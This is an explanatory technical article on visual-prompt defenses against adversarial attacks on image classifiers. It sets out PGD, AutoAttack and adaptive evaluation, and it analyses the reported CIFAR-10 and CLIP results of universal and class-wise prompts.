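# Prompt-based defenses against adversarial perturbations in image classifiers, compared with adversarial training and input denoising

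## What is a prompt-based defense, and how is a defense tested?

An image classifier is a trained neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make the classifier fail by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A prompt-based defense tries to prevent this by adding a fixed, learned pattern, called a visual prompt, to each picture before classification. The defense does not change the weights of the classifier it protects, which is called the target model.

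Such a pattern can look strong against one attack and useless against another, so this section describes the attacks before discussing how well the pattern works.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that is close to a correctly classified image but receives a wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances commonly used to measure closeness. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value changes too much. None of the three matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

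The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. The usual L∞ budget for small photographs is 8/255. Image files store each color channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each channel value by up to eight levels. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

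An attacker can choose a change of up to eight levels for every pixel, which is very little for one pixel but adds up across a picture. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 color values. If every value changes by the full eight levels, the L2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that testers often use on the same pictures. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without the norm and the budget.

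Two percentages summarize a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test pictures that the system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy tends to be too high, because nobody can try every allowed perturbation and a picture counts as robust whenever the attack fails to find one that causes an error. A weak attack therefore makes any defense look better. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that a suboptimal attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

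### How the attacks work

The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the same loss that trains classifiers, usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label $y$. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights $\theta$. PGD raises it by adjusting the pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step for an L∞ budget as

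$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255, each step of the attack moves every color value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, which the gradient gives. If that direction is up for the example pixel at 120, the first step moves it to 122, while the other 3,071 values each move in their own direction. If the direction stays up, the pixel reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, which is outside the budget, so the projection $\Pi$ clips it back to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel's value moves back down. Many testers start from a random point inside the budget. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

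Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture made PGD the default test, but PGD can fail badly when the tester picks a poor step size or when the loss function is poorly suited to gradient-based search.

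Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove those failures. It combines four attacks and leaves the tester nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far.
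- Auto-PGD on a second loss compares the raw score of the correct label with that of a rival, and divides by a gap between the top scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged. The attack tries nine rival labels in turn.
- FAB, also gradient-based, searches for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per picture, and relies only on the scores that come back.

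A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different pictures. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They describe the ensemble as a minimal test and do not claim it is the ultimate attack.

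Minimum-norm attacks turn the question around. PGD takes a budget and looks for an error inside it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest error, wherever that lies:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f_\theta(x+\delta)_k \neq y.$$

The constraint is awkward to optimize, so the Carlini-Wagner attack replaces it with a penalty that applies while the picture is still classified correctly. It then searches for the right penalty weight for each picture, which is slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best weight on handwritten digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$. The paper's own attack, DDN, uses no penalty. At each iteration it steps along the gradient and places the result on a sphere around the original picture. The sphere shrinks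 by a small factor if the current picture already fools the model, and grows otherwise. DDN attacked 1,000 large photographs in under ten minutes, while Carlini-Wagner needed more than 35 hours.

A minimum-norm attack outputs a distance for each picture, and a tester converts these distances into robust accuracy by counting the pictures whose distance exceeds ε. These attacks tend to stop just past the point where the label flips. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomized classifiers because its pictures sit so near the boundary that a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the attack. Adding a visual prompt is also a small variation, so a minimum-norm attack computed without the prompt is a particularly easy test for a prompt-based defense to pass.

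### Three places to intervene

A defender can change the weights, clean the picture, or add something to it. Adversarial training changes the weights. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which in practice means running PGD on each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images.

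Denoising, also known as purification, leaves $\theta$ alone and puts a module $g$ in front of the classifier. The module tries to turn the attacked picture back into something like the original:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k f_\theta\big(g(x+\delta)\big)_k.$$

Prompting also leaves $\theta$ alone, but what stands in front is only an addition. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, took the worst-case loss from adversarial training and changed the quantity that training may adjust. With $v$ for the prompt, the core of their objective is

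$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta+v),\, y)\Big], \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}.$$

The attacker moves first and alters the picture; the defender then adds $v$. (A prompt can also act on the picture's frequencies, in which case the addition happens in its Fourier spectrum.)

A universal prompt is a single pattern $v$ added to every picture, so unlike a denoiser, it does not respond to the picture it receives. The clean picture $x$ becomes $x+v$, and the attacked picture $x+\delta$ becomes $x+\delta+v$. Apart from any clipping at the ends of the pixel scale, the difference between them is still $\delta$, so the prompt does not remove the perturbation. It shifts both pictures to another region of the input space and can help only if the classifier is less sensitive there. With class-wise prompts, one for each label, the choice of prompt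 can depend on the picture, but this requires a rule for choosing when the label is unknown.

Current work on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text, still uses a similar division. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) sorts defenses into three groups: those that retrain the image encoder, those that tune prompts while keeping the encoders frozen, and those that intervene only at test time.

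### Where visual prompts came from

Steering a frozen network with one learned pattern began as an attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made them do unrelated tasks. In one experiment, they placed a 36-by-36 picture of white squares in the middle of a 299-by-299 frame and learned the frame's pixels without changing the network's weights. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so that a prediction of the third label meant "three squares". With a learned frame, six networks counted the squares correctly in 97.6 to 99.99 percent of cases.

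Elsayed and colleagues also explained why this requires a nonlinear network, and their argument carries over to defense. Suppose the classifier's score is linear, with weights $w$. Then

$$w\cdot(x+\delta+v) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta + w\cdot v.$$

In a linear classifier, the prompt adds a constant that shifts every picture toward the same label and leaves the attacker's term $w\cdot\delta$ unchanged. Any real protection from a universal prompt must therefore come from how the network's nonlinear layers combine the prompt with the picture.

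An adversarial attack usually searches for the perturbation that gives the classifier the highest loss. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) searched for the one with the lowest loss, producing patches and surface textures that make an object easier to recognize. They learned one patch per class, pasting it at random positions and angles during training. A patch covering 5 percent of an ImageNet picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of corruption.

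That is a large gain, but the setting was easier than the one a defense faces. Salman and colleagues had in mind a designer who owns the object, such as a drone operator painting a landing pad. The designer knows the correct class and can apply the matching patch, whereas a defense that receives an unlabeled picture does not know the class. The corruptions also did not come from an opponent who adapts to the patch.

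Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "prompt" for images in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*. They borrowed it from language models, where well-chosen text steers a model without retraining. Their prompt was a border of 69,840 learned numbers, 30 pixels wide, along the edges of a 224-by-224 picture. Adding it to the input of a frozen CLIP raised average accuracy on 12 datasets from 54.2 percent with a text prompt alone to 78.2 percent. On ordinary image classifiers, the method was far less accurate than the standard lightweight alternative, which trains a new final layer on the frozen network's features. The method was meant to adapt models to new tasks, and the work did not involve an attacker.

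Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* that researchers use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. Their paper reserves the first term for changes to the input image and the second for learned vectors inserted among the network's internal features. Here, "visual prompt" means a change to the input image unless the text says otherwise.

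### What the attacker knows

The tester computes an oblivious attack on the target model alone, as if the defense did not exist. An adaptive attack targets the complete pipeline, including the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that an adversary builds after the defense is fully specified, exploiting knowledge of the defense and limited only by the agreed threat model.

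A toy classifier shows how much a test result can depend on whether the attacker knows about the defense. The classifier measures a picture's average brightness and answers "night" below 0.50 and "day" otherwise. A night scene has brightness 0.48, and the attacker's budget is a change of 0.05. An oblivious minimum-norm attack adds 0.021, which raises the brightness to 0.501 and changes the answer to "day". The defender then adds a prompt that darkens every picture by 0.02. This lowers the attacked picture's brightness to 0.481, so the classifier answers "night" again and the tester records a success for the defense. An attacker who knows about the prompt can add 0.041 instead, which is still within budget. The brightness is then 0.501 after the prompt is applied, and the classifier answers "day".

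For this one picture, the prompt doubled the distance the attacker had to cover. It also made the classifier mislabel an unaltered day scene, whose brightness of 0.51 now reaches it as 0.49. An oblivious test would not have revealed the doubling and would have made the defense look much stronger than it is.

In real classifiers, which have thousands of inputs, the direction of an attack matters as well as its size. Oblivious PGD follows the gradient at $x$, but the defended system responds according to the gradient at $x+v$. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) advise testers to include every component of a defense in the attack, especially preprocessing. For a universal prompt, this means adding $v$ before each gradient computation, which adds almost no computation, so testers have no good technical reason to omit it. Class-wise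 prompts are harder to handle because the selection rule can switch abruptly from one prompt to another. For components that block gradients, Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard method in which the attacker runs the real component forward but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient backward. For components with random behavior, the attacker averages gradients over many draws.

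Even an attack on the full pipeline can give misleading results if there is gradient masking. The gradients then give the attack poor directions, or none, although the same adversarial examples still exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses that a failed optimization does not mean that the set of harmful perturbations has shrunk.

Croce and Hein show how rescaling a model's scores can make PGD fail. If a model's raw scores for two labels are 5 and 3, it assigns the first label a probability of 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model looks invulnerable even though it is as easy to fool as before. This is why AutoAttack includes a loss that such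 rescaling doesn't affect and an attack that needs no gradients.

Papers often describe their evaluation as "white-box", but the term does not always mean that the attacker knew everything. Rony and colleagues use it for perfect knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and weights. Croce and colleagues specify that the attacker also knows what the defense does at test time and has the parameters of any auxiliary model. The two descriptions are equivalent for a bare network, but they can differ once a prompt is added. A tester can use every weight and exact gradient of the target model, leave out the prompt, and truthfully report a white-box attack that was also oblivious. Even a stronger attack such as AutoAttack is oblivious if it is run on the target model alone.

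Chen and colleagues' wording leaves open whether their test attacks take the prompt into account. Their training attacks do, because the training objective places the prompt inside the attacker's maximization. For testing, they define robust accuracy as accuracy on prompted adversarial examples "against the victim model", which could mean the model with or without its prompt.

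## Can one prompt added to every image make a classifier robust?

According to published results, adding one prompt made of pixels to every image does little to make an ordinary classifier robust. Chen and colleagues trained such a prompt on CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy from zero to about 17 percent but lowered clean accuracy from about 95 percent to 28 percent. They gave this failure as their reason for using separate prompts for each class instead.

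### The training objective

Chen and colleagues' full objective adds the loss on unattacked pictures to the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{v}\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+v),\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta+v),\, y)\Big], \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}.$$

λ sets the weight of the unattacked pictures in the sum, and Chen and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. Training alternates between attacking the pictures and updating the prompt $v$. The attack keeps the prompt fixed and uses ten steps of PGD to search for the change of up to 8/255 that most raises the loss on each prompted training picture. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$ to lower the sum while those changes stay fixed. Without the worst-case term, the objective yields an ordinary visual prompt like those Bahng and colleagues used.

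Even when the clean and attacked losses have equal weights, confident mistakes dominate the sum because cross-entropy has no upper limit. In an invented example, the classifier with one candidate prompt gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the clean picture and 0.0001 on the attacked one, for losses of 0.05 and 9.21. With another candidate, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on both pictures, for a loss of 1.61 each time. Training would favor the second prompt because its total loss is 3.22 rather than 9.26, even though a probability of 0.2 may well be too low for the clean picture to get its correct label. In this example, λ would have to be nearly 5 to reverse the choice. Chen and colleagues give results for no other value of λ, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy would have been preserved, or how much robustness would have been reduced, by giving clean images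 more weight.

*When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes a frame as the typical form of prompt, and Chen and colleagues use one 8 pixels wide. If the frame lies over the edges of the picture, as in Bahng and colleagues' design, it covers 768 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and contains 2,304 learned numbers. Extending it over the whole picture would add only 768 more numbers. Adversarial training could adjust all of the roughly 11 million weights in the target model, a standard convolutional network called ResNet18. The attacker chooses 3,072 new values for every picture.

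### Why a fixed shift protects so little

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a universal prompt having too little capacity to counter perturbations that the attacker tailors to each image, but they offer no derivation. Apart from Elsayed and colleagues' point about linear classifiers, the argument and toy examples below follow from the definition of a universal prompt and do not come from any cited work.

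Write the prompted classifier as $g(x) = f_\theta(x+v)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla g(x) = \nabla f_\theta(x+v).$$

Adding a prompt $v$ to an image $x$ shifts the image but leaves the adversarial perturbation δ unchanged, so the prompted model is exactly as sensitive at $x$ as the original model is at $x+v$. Ignoring clipping, the prompted model's robust accuracy on a test set therefore equals the original model's robust accuracy on the same test set with $v$ added to every image. Training a universal prompt means searching for a single $v$ that shifts the whole dataset to where the frozen model is already robust and still labels the images correctly.

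A linear classifier has no such place. Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score $3x_1 - x_2$ and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The margin of an example is the distance of its score from zero, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 lowers the score of a positive example by 0.3 by decreasing $x_1$, and by another 0.1 by increasing $x_2$. The worst-case loss of margin is 0.4 for every example and every prompt, because the weights are the same everywhere.

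Now add the prompt (0.2, 0.1), which raises every score by 0.5, and consider one example of each class with a margin of 0.3.

| Example | Margin without prompt | Worst case without prompt | Margin with prompt | Worst case with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Negative | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The positive example is now safe, but the classifier gets the negative one wrong even without an attack. The average worst-case margin is still −0.1, because the prompt raises one class's margin by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. Robust accuracy on the pair has nevertheless risen from zero to one half, while clean accuracy has fallen from one to one half. A defense can thus raise robust accuracy simply by favoring some labels over others.

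A prompt can make a nonlinear classifier more robust. Consider a classifier whose score is $x_1 + 5\max(0, x_2)$, so the second input has no effect unless it is positive. A negative example at (−0.3, −0.05) scores −0.3, and a positive one at (0.3, −0.05) scores 0.3. An attacker who raises both inputs of the negative example by 0.1 brings its score to −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, so it is misclassified as positive. If a prompt lowers the second input by 0.05, the same attack raises that input only to zero, and the worst-case score is −0.2. The positive example's worst-case score remains 0.2, and the prompt changes neither example's score when there is no attack.

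So a single prompt can, in principle, give real protection. It works in this example because the same brittle unit makes every picture vulnerable, and a small shift turns that unit off without disturbing the useful input. But a trained network has many units, and the ones an attacker can exploit may differ from picture to picture. Training adjusts the shared prompt to protect each picture, and much of the adjustment for one picture can cancel out the adjustment for another.

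A single fixed pattern can make a network misclassify most images it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) computed such patterns from 10,000 training images. Under an L∞ limit, they fooled two older networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, on more than 90 percent of validation images. Many different patterns worked for the same network. Defending with a fixed pattern is harder, because it has to keep every image correctly classified, along with every altered version the attacker can make. An attacker's pattern succeeds if it pushes most images to any wrong label.

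A fixed pixel pattern can remove part of an attack only through clipping. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and the prompt adds 0.3, the sum is clipped to 1.0, even if the attacker changes the pixel by 8/255. But clipping also erases the image's original value at that pixel. A strong enough frame would blank out most of a CIFAR-10 image, leaving a 16-by-16 window in the middle, which would reduce both clean accuracy and the number of pixels the attacker could use. Chen and colleagues require prompted pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, but their accuracy figures do not show how much of the effect comes from clipping.

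### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues started with a normally trained ResNet18 and tested it against PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacks may have been computed without the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary visual prompt | 94.48 | 0 | 0 |
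| Universal adversarial prompt | 27.75 | 16.9 | 16.7 |

The ordinary prompt did not help. The model had already learned this task, so there was little accuracy to gain. The training objective also included no attacks, so optimizing it did not favor robust regions.

Comparing the universal adversarial prompt's robust accuracy with zero overstates its benefit. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of pictures in its ten classes, so a classifier that answers "truck" to everything scores 10 percent both on clean pictures and under any attack at any budget. The prompt's robust accuracy was about seven percentage points above that baseline, and the prompt lowered clean accuracy by 67 points. It may have worked partly as the linear example does, by pushing most pictures toward a few labels and getting those classes right. A breakdown by class would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues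 publish one only for their class-wise prompts.

Increasing PGD from ten steps to 100 lowered the defense's accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images. This suggests that ten steps were enough to find nearly all the adversarial examples PGD could find. It doesn't rule out gradient masking, since every attack in the comparison relied on gradients.

### Starting from a model that is already robust

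If a universal prompt can only relocate the data, it should work better on a model with more robust regions. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) provide a test of this in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They mainly propose text prompts for CLIP, but they also ran Chen and colleagues' visual prompting for comparison. They presumably learned a single visual prompt, because they applied it to datasets with entirely different classes, which would make little sense for class-wise prompts.

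The CLIP image encoder in these experiments had already been adversarially trained. With hand-written text prompts, it averaged 33.0 percent clean accuracy and 10.3 percent robust accuracy over 11 datasets, with robustness tested using PGD-100 at an L∞ budget of 4/255. A visual prompt trained on all the available data (100 pictures per class for ImageNet) raised these averages to 34.4 and 13.1 percent. At a budget of 1/255, it raised clean accuracy from 45.2 to 50.6 percent and robust accuracy from 32.1 to 39.0 percent. With only one training picture per class, the visual prompt made almost no difference at either budget.

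These gains are modest, but clean and robust accuracy rose together, whereas on the ordinary ResNet18 one fell sharply as the other rose. Li and colleagues got considerably more robustness by training a new final layer on attacked images while keeping the rest of the image encoder frozen. At 4/255, this reached 54.9 percent clean and 27.5 percent robust accuracy on the same data. When they started from a CLIP without adversarial training, neither the visual prompt nor the other lightweight methods could effectively improve robustness. They find this fairly unsurprising, because such methods can adjust so few parameters compared with the size of the encoders.

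### A universal prompt with much better numbers

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report results for a universal prompt that seem to contradict all this. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets its position). One learned prompt changes the amplitudes and another changes the phases, and in this experiment every image received the same pair. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ResNet18, the pair raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0 to 31.81 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 94.83 to 87.54 percent. On an adversarially trained ResNet18, robust accuracy rose from 44.94 to 51.92 percent and clean accuracy barely changed, from 84.22 to 84.56 percent.

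Xu and colleagues included the universal version only as a comparison for their class-wise prompts, which reached 37.34 percent on the ordinary model and 52.31 percent on the adversarially trained one. A single pair therefore produced most of the measured gain.

Part of the difference from Chen and colleagues' result may be real, because the translation argument does not cover phase prompts. Adding a fixed amount to the phase of a wave pattern shifts the whole pattern, including the attacker's contribution, so the classifier receives a rearranged version of the perturbation δ. A perturbation computed for the model without the prompt may therefore lose much of its effect, although an attacker who knows the prompt can allow for the rearrangement in advance.

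The 31.81 percent and the 17 percent are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues used PGD, while Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test on the same system. But Xu and colleagues test attacks that pass through the prompt in a separate experiment, with prompts retrained for it, so their main AutoAttack figures appear to come from attacking the model without the prompt. The need for retraining also suggests that they trained their standard prompts on attacked pictures computed without the prompt. Chen and colleagues' training attack adapts to the prompt after every update. A prompt is much easier to train when the attacked pictures stay the same, and this alone could account for much of the extra clean accuracy.

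## Does a separate pixel prompt for each class work better?

Giving each class its own pixel prompt works better than sharing one universal prompt, but only with a particular way of choosing among the prompts. Even then, the classifier loses more than a third of its clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues call their version class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP). On CIFAR-10, it roughly doubled both the clean and the robust accuracy of their universal prompt. Their first class-wise prompts did worse than the universal prompt, and most of the final design fixes that problem.

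### Choosing a prompt without knowing the class

C-AVP learns ten frames for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, written $v_1$ to $v_{10}$. A test picture arrives without a label, so the defense needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule adds each prompt in turn, runs the frozen classifier on each result, and keeps only the confidence in that prompt's own class. The class with the highest such confidence is the answer:

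$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} f_\theta(x + v_i)_i.$$

Here is an invented example with three classes and a picture of a dog. Each row gives the classifier's confidences after the defense adds one prompt.

| Prompt added | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prompt | **0.30** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Dog prompt | 0.10 | **0.85** | 0.05 |
| Truck prompt | 0.15 | 0.55 | **0.30** |

The rule compares the three numbers on the diagonal, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.30, and returns "dog". It ignores the other six.

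With a universal prompt, the defended system is the target model applied to images that are all shifted by the same amount. Under this rule, the classifier instead computes each class's score from a differently shifted copy of the image. That gives class-wise prompts more room to help, except in a linear classifier, where each prompt still only adds a constant to its own class's score.

### What goes wrong when each prompt trains alone

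The first version, which Chen and colleagues call C-AVP-v0, kept the universal prompt's objective but trained each prompt only on images of its own class. The objective has no term linking the prompts, so the ten are trained independently. On a normally trained ResNet18, they reached 19.69 percent clean accuracy and 13.91 percent robust accuracy under PGD-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The universal prompt did better, at 27.75 and 16.9 percent, with a tenth as many learned parameters.

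The cause is the training objective. While the dog prompt is being trained, the correct label is always "dog", so a prompt that makes the classifier return "dog" for every picture achieves a very low loss, with or without an attack. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the classifier gave nearly every test picture the label of whichever prompt they added.

They compare this to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network return a label the attacker chose. In a typical backdoor attack, someone has tampered with the network's training so that it reacts to the pattern. Here, optimizing the prompt was enough, without any tampering with the target model. This is not very surprising, because a faint universal perturbation can already mislead an ordinary network on most images, and a prompt frame does not have to be faint.

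Triggers defeat the selection rule. The same invented dog picture might produce these confidences after separate training:

| Prompt added | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prompt | **0.97** | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Dog prompt | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.05 |
| Truck prompt | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.94** |

The rule now compares 0.97, 0.90 and 0.94 and returns "cat". The dog prompt works as trained, and its confidence of 0.90 is higher than the 0.85 in the earlier table. But the cat and truck prompts are just as good at producing their own labels, so the answer depends on small differences between three high numbers. Those differences depend more on the prompts than on the picture.

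Testing each picture with the prompt for its true class would hide this. C-AVP-v0 would probably score close to 100 percent on clean pictures, because the prompt would give away the label.

### Three losses that tie the prompts together

Chen and colleagues responded by training all ten prompts jointly with three extra losses. Each loss compares entries in a table like the two above, with one row per prompt and one column per label.

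A selection loss builds the test-time rule into training. It compares entries on the diagonal, and requires the true class to get more confidence from its own prompt than any other class gets from its own:

$$\ell_{\text{select}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max\Big\{\max_{k\neq y} f_\theta(x+v_k)_k - f_\theta(x+v_y)_y,\; -\tau\Big\}.$$

A trigger loss compares entries within the row of a mismatched prompt. If the cat prompt lands on a dog picture, the confidence in "cat" should stay below the confidence in "dog". With $N$ classes, the loss is

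$$\ell_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,:\,y\neq i} \max\big\{f_\theta(x+v_i)_i - f_\theta(x+v_i)_y,\; -\tau\big\}.$$

A matching loss compares entries within the true label's column. The dog prompt should produce more confidence in "dog" than the cat prompt or the truck prompt does:

$$\ell_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max\Big\{\max_{k\neq y} f_\theta(x+v_k)_y - f_\theta(x+v_y)_y,\; -\tau\Big\}.$$

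The threshold τ is 0.1. Once the gap for a picture reaches that size, the loss is at its minimum, so the picture stops influencing the prompts through that loss. The full objective adds the three losses, each with weight γ = 3, to the C-AVP-v0 objective summed over the classes.

In the table with the trigger error, the trigger loss is large: 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95 for the cat prompt and 0.94 − 0.04 = 0.90 for the truck prompt. The selection loss is only 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07, because the rule chose wrongly by a narrow margin. Since "dog" gets 0.90 from its own prompt and at most 0.04 from the others, the matching loss is already at its minimum of −0.1, so it cannot detect triggers on its own.

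The trigger loss also fails to penalize some errors. Suppose the cat prompt gives the dog picture 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", while the dog prompt gives 0.40 for "dog", 0.35 for "cat" and 0.25 for "truck". Both prompts make "dog" the most likely label, and the trigger loss for the cat prompt is at its minimum. But the rule compares 0.45 with 0.40 and chooses "cat". The trigger loss doesn't penalize this error because it never compares confidences across prompts. The selection and matching losses both do penalize it.

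If the trigger and matching losses are both at their minimum for a picture, the rule has to be right. Combining the two conditions gives, for every wrong class $k$,

$$f_\theta(x+v_k)_k \;\le\; f_\theta(x+v_k)_y - \tau \;\le\; f_\theta(x+v_y)_y - 2\tau.$$

The selection loss is then at its minimum as well, so it matters only for pictures on which the other two losses have not fully succeeded. This guarantee covers only unattacked training pictures, because Chen and colleagues' formulas average the three extra losses over those pictures. The attack appears only in the part inherited from C-AVP-v0. Joint training therefore trains the prompts to support a correct choice on clean pictures, but not directly on attacked ones.

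### How much the repair achieved

The ablation, which trains the prompts without some of the losses, confirms that triggers were a large part of the problem. All figures are percentages for the normally trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD-10 at 8/255. As with the universal prompt, the test attacks may not have included the prompts.

| Training losses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
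| No extra losses (C-AVP-v0) | 19.69 | 13.91 |
| Trigger loss only | 40.01 | 25.40 |
| All three losses (C-AVP) | 57.57 | 34.75 |

The trigger loss alone accounts for slightly more than half of the total improvement in both clean and robust accuracy. Adding the other losses accounts for the remaining 17.6 points of clean accuracy and 9.4 points of robust accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy rose almost in proportion. Robust accuracy is 60 percent of clean accuracy for C-AVP, 63 percent with the trigger loss alone and 61 percent for the universal prompt. C-AVP therefore seems to have higher robust accuracy mainly because it classifies more clean pictures correctly, and much less because it protects a larger share of those correctly classified pictures. This is consistent with its extra losses, which use only clean pictures.

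The repair is also far from complete. C-AVP mislabels about 4,200 of the 10,000 unattacked test pictures, whereas the bare ResNet18 mislabels about 500. Robust accuracy fell slightly with more PGD steps, from 34.75 percent at ten steps to 34.51 at 50 and 33.63 at 100. Most of that drop came after step 50, so even more steps would probably lower it further.

### Why later reproductions disagree

Other researchers have used C-AVP as a baseline and reported very different results for it. Xu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with two selection rules. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested it on CLIP in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness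 Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*.

| Source | Target model and data | Selection rule | Attack and L∞ budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Try every prompt | PGD-10, 8/255 | 57.57 | 34.75 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Try every prompt | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 52.17 | 32.26 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Follow the predicted label | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 92.67 | 0.61 |
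| Huang and colleagues | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Unspecified | PGD-20, 1/255 | 50.2 | 31.3 |
| Jia and colleagues | CLIP, average of 11 datasets | Unspecified | PGD-100, 1/255 | 33.59 | 14.28 |

Xu and colleagues' two runs are the most informative because they use the same target model, data and attack. The run with the original rule came fairly close to the original figures. Changing the rule raised clean accuracy by 40 points and removed almost all of the robustness.

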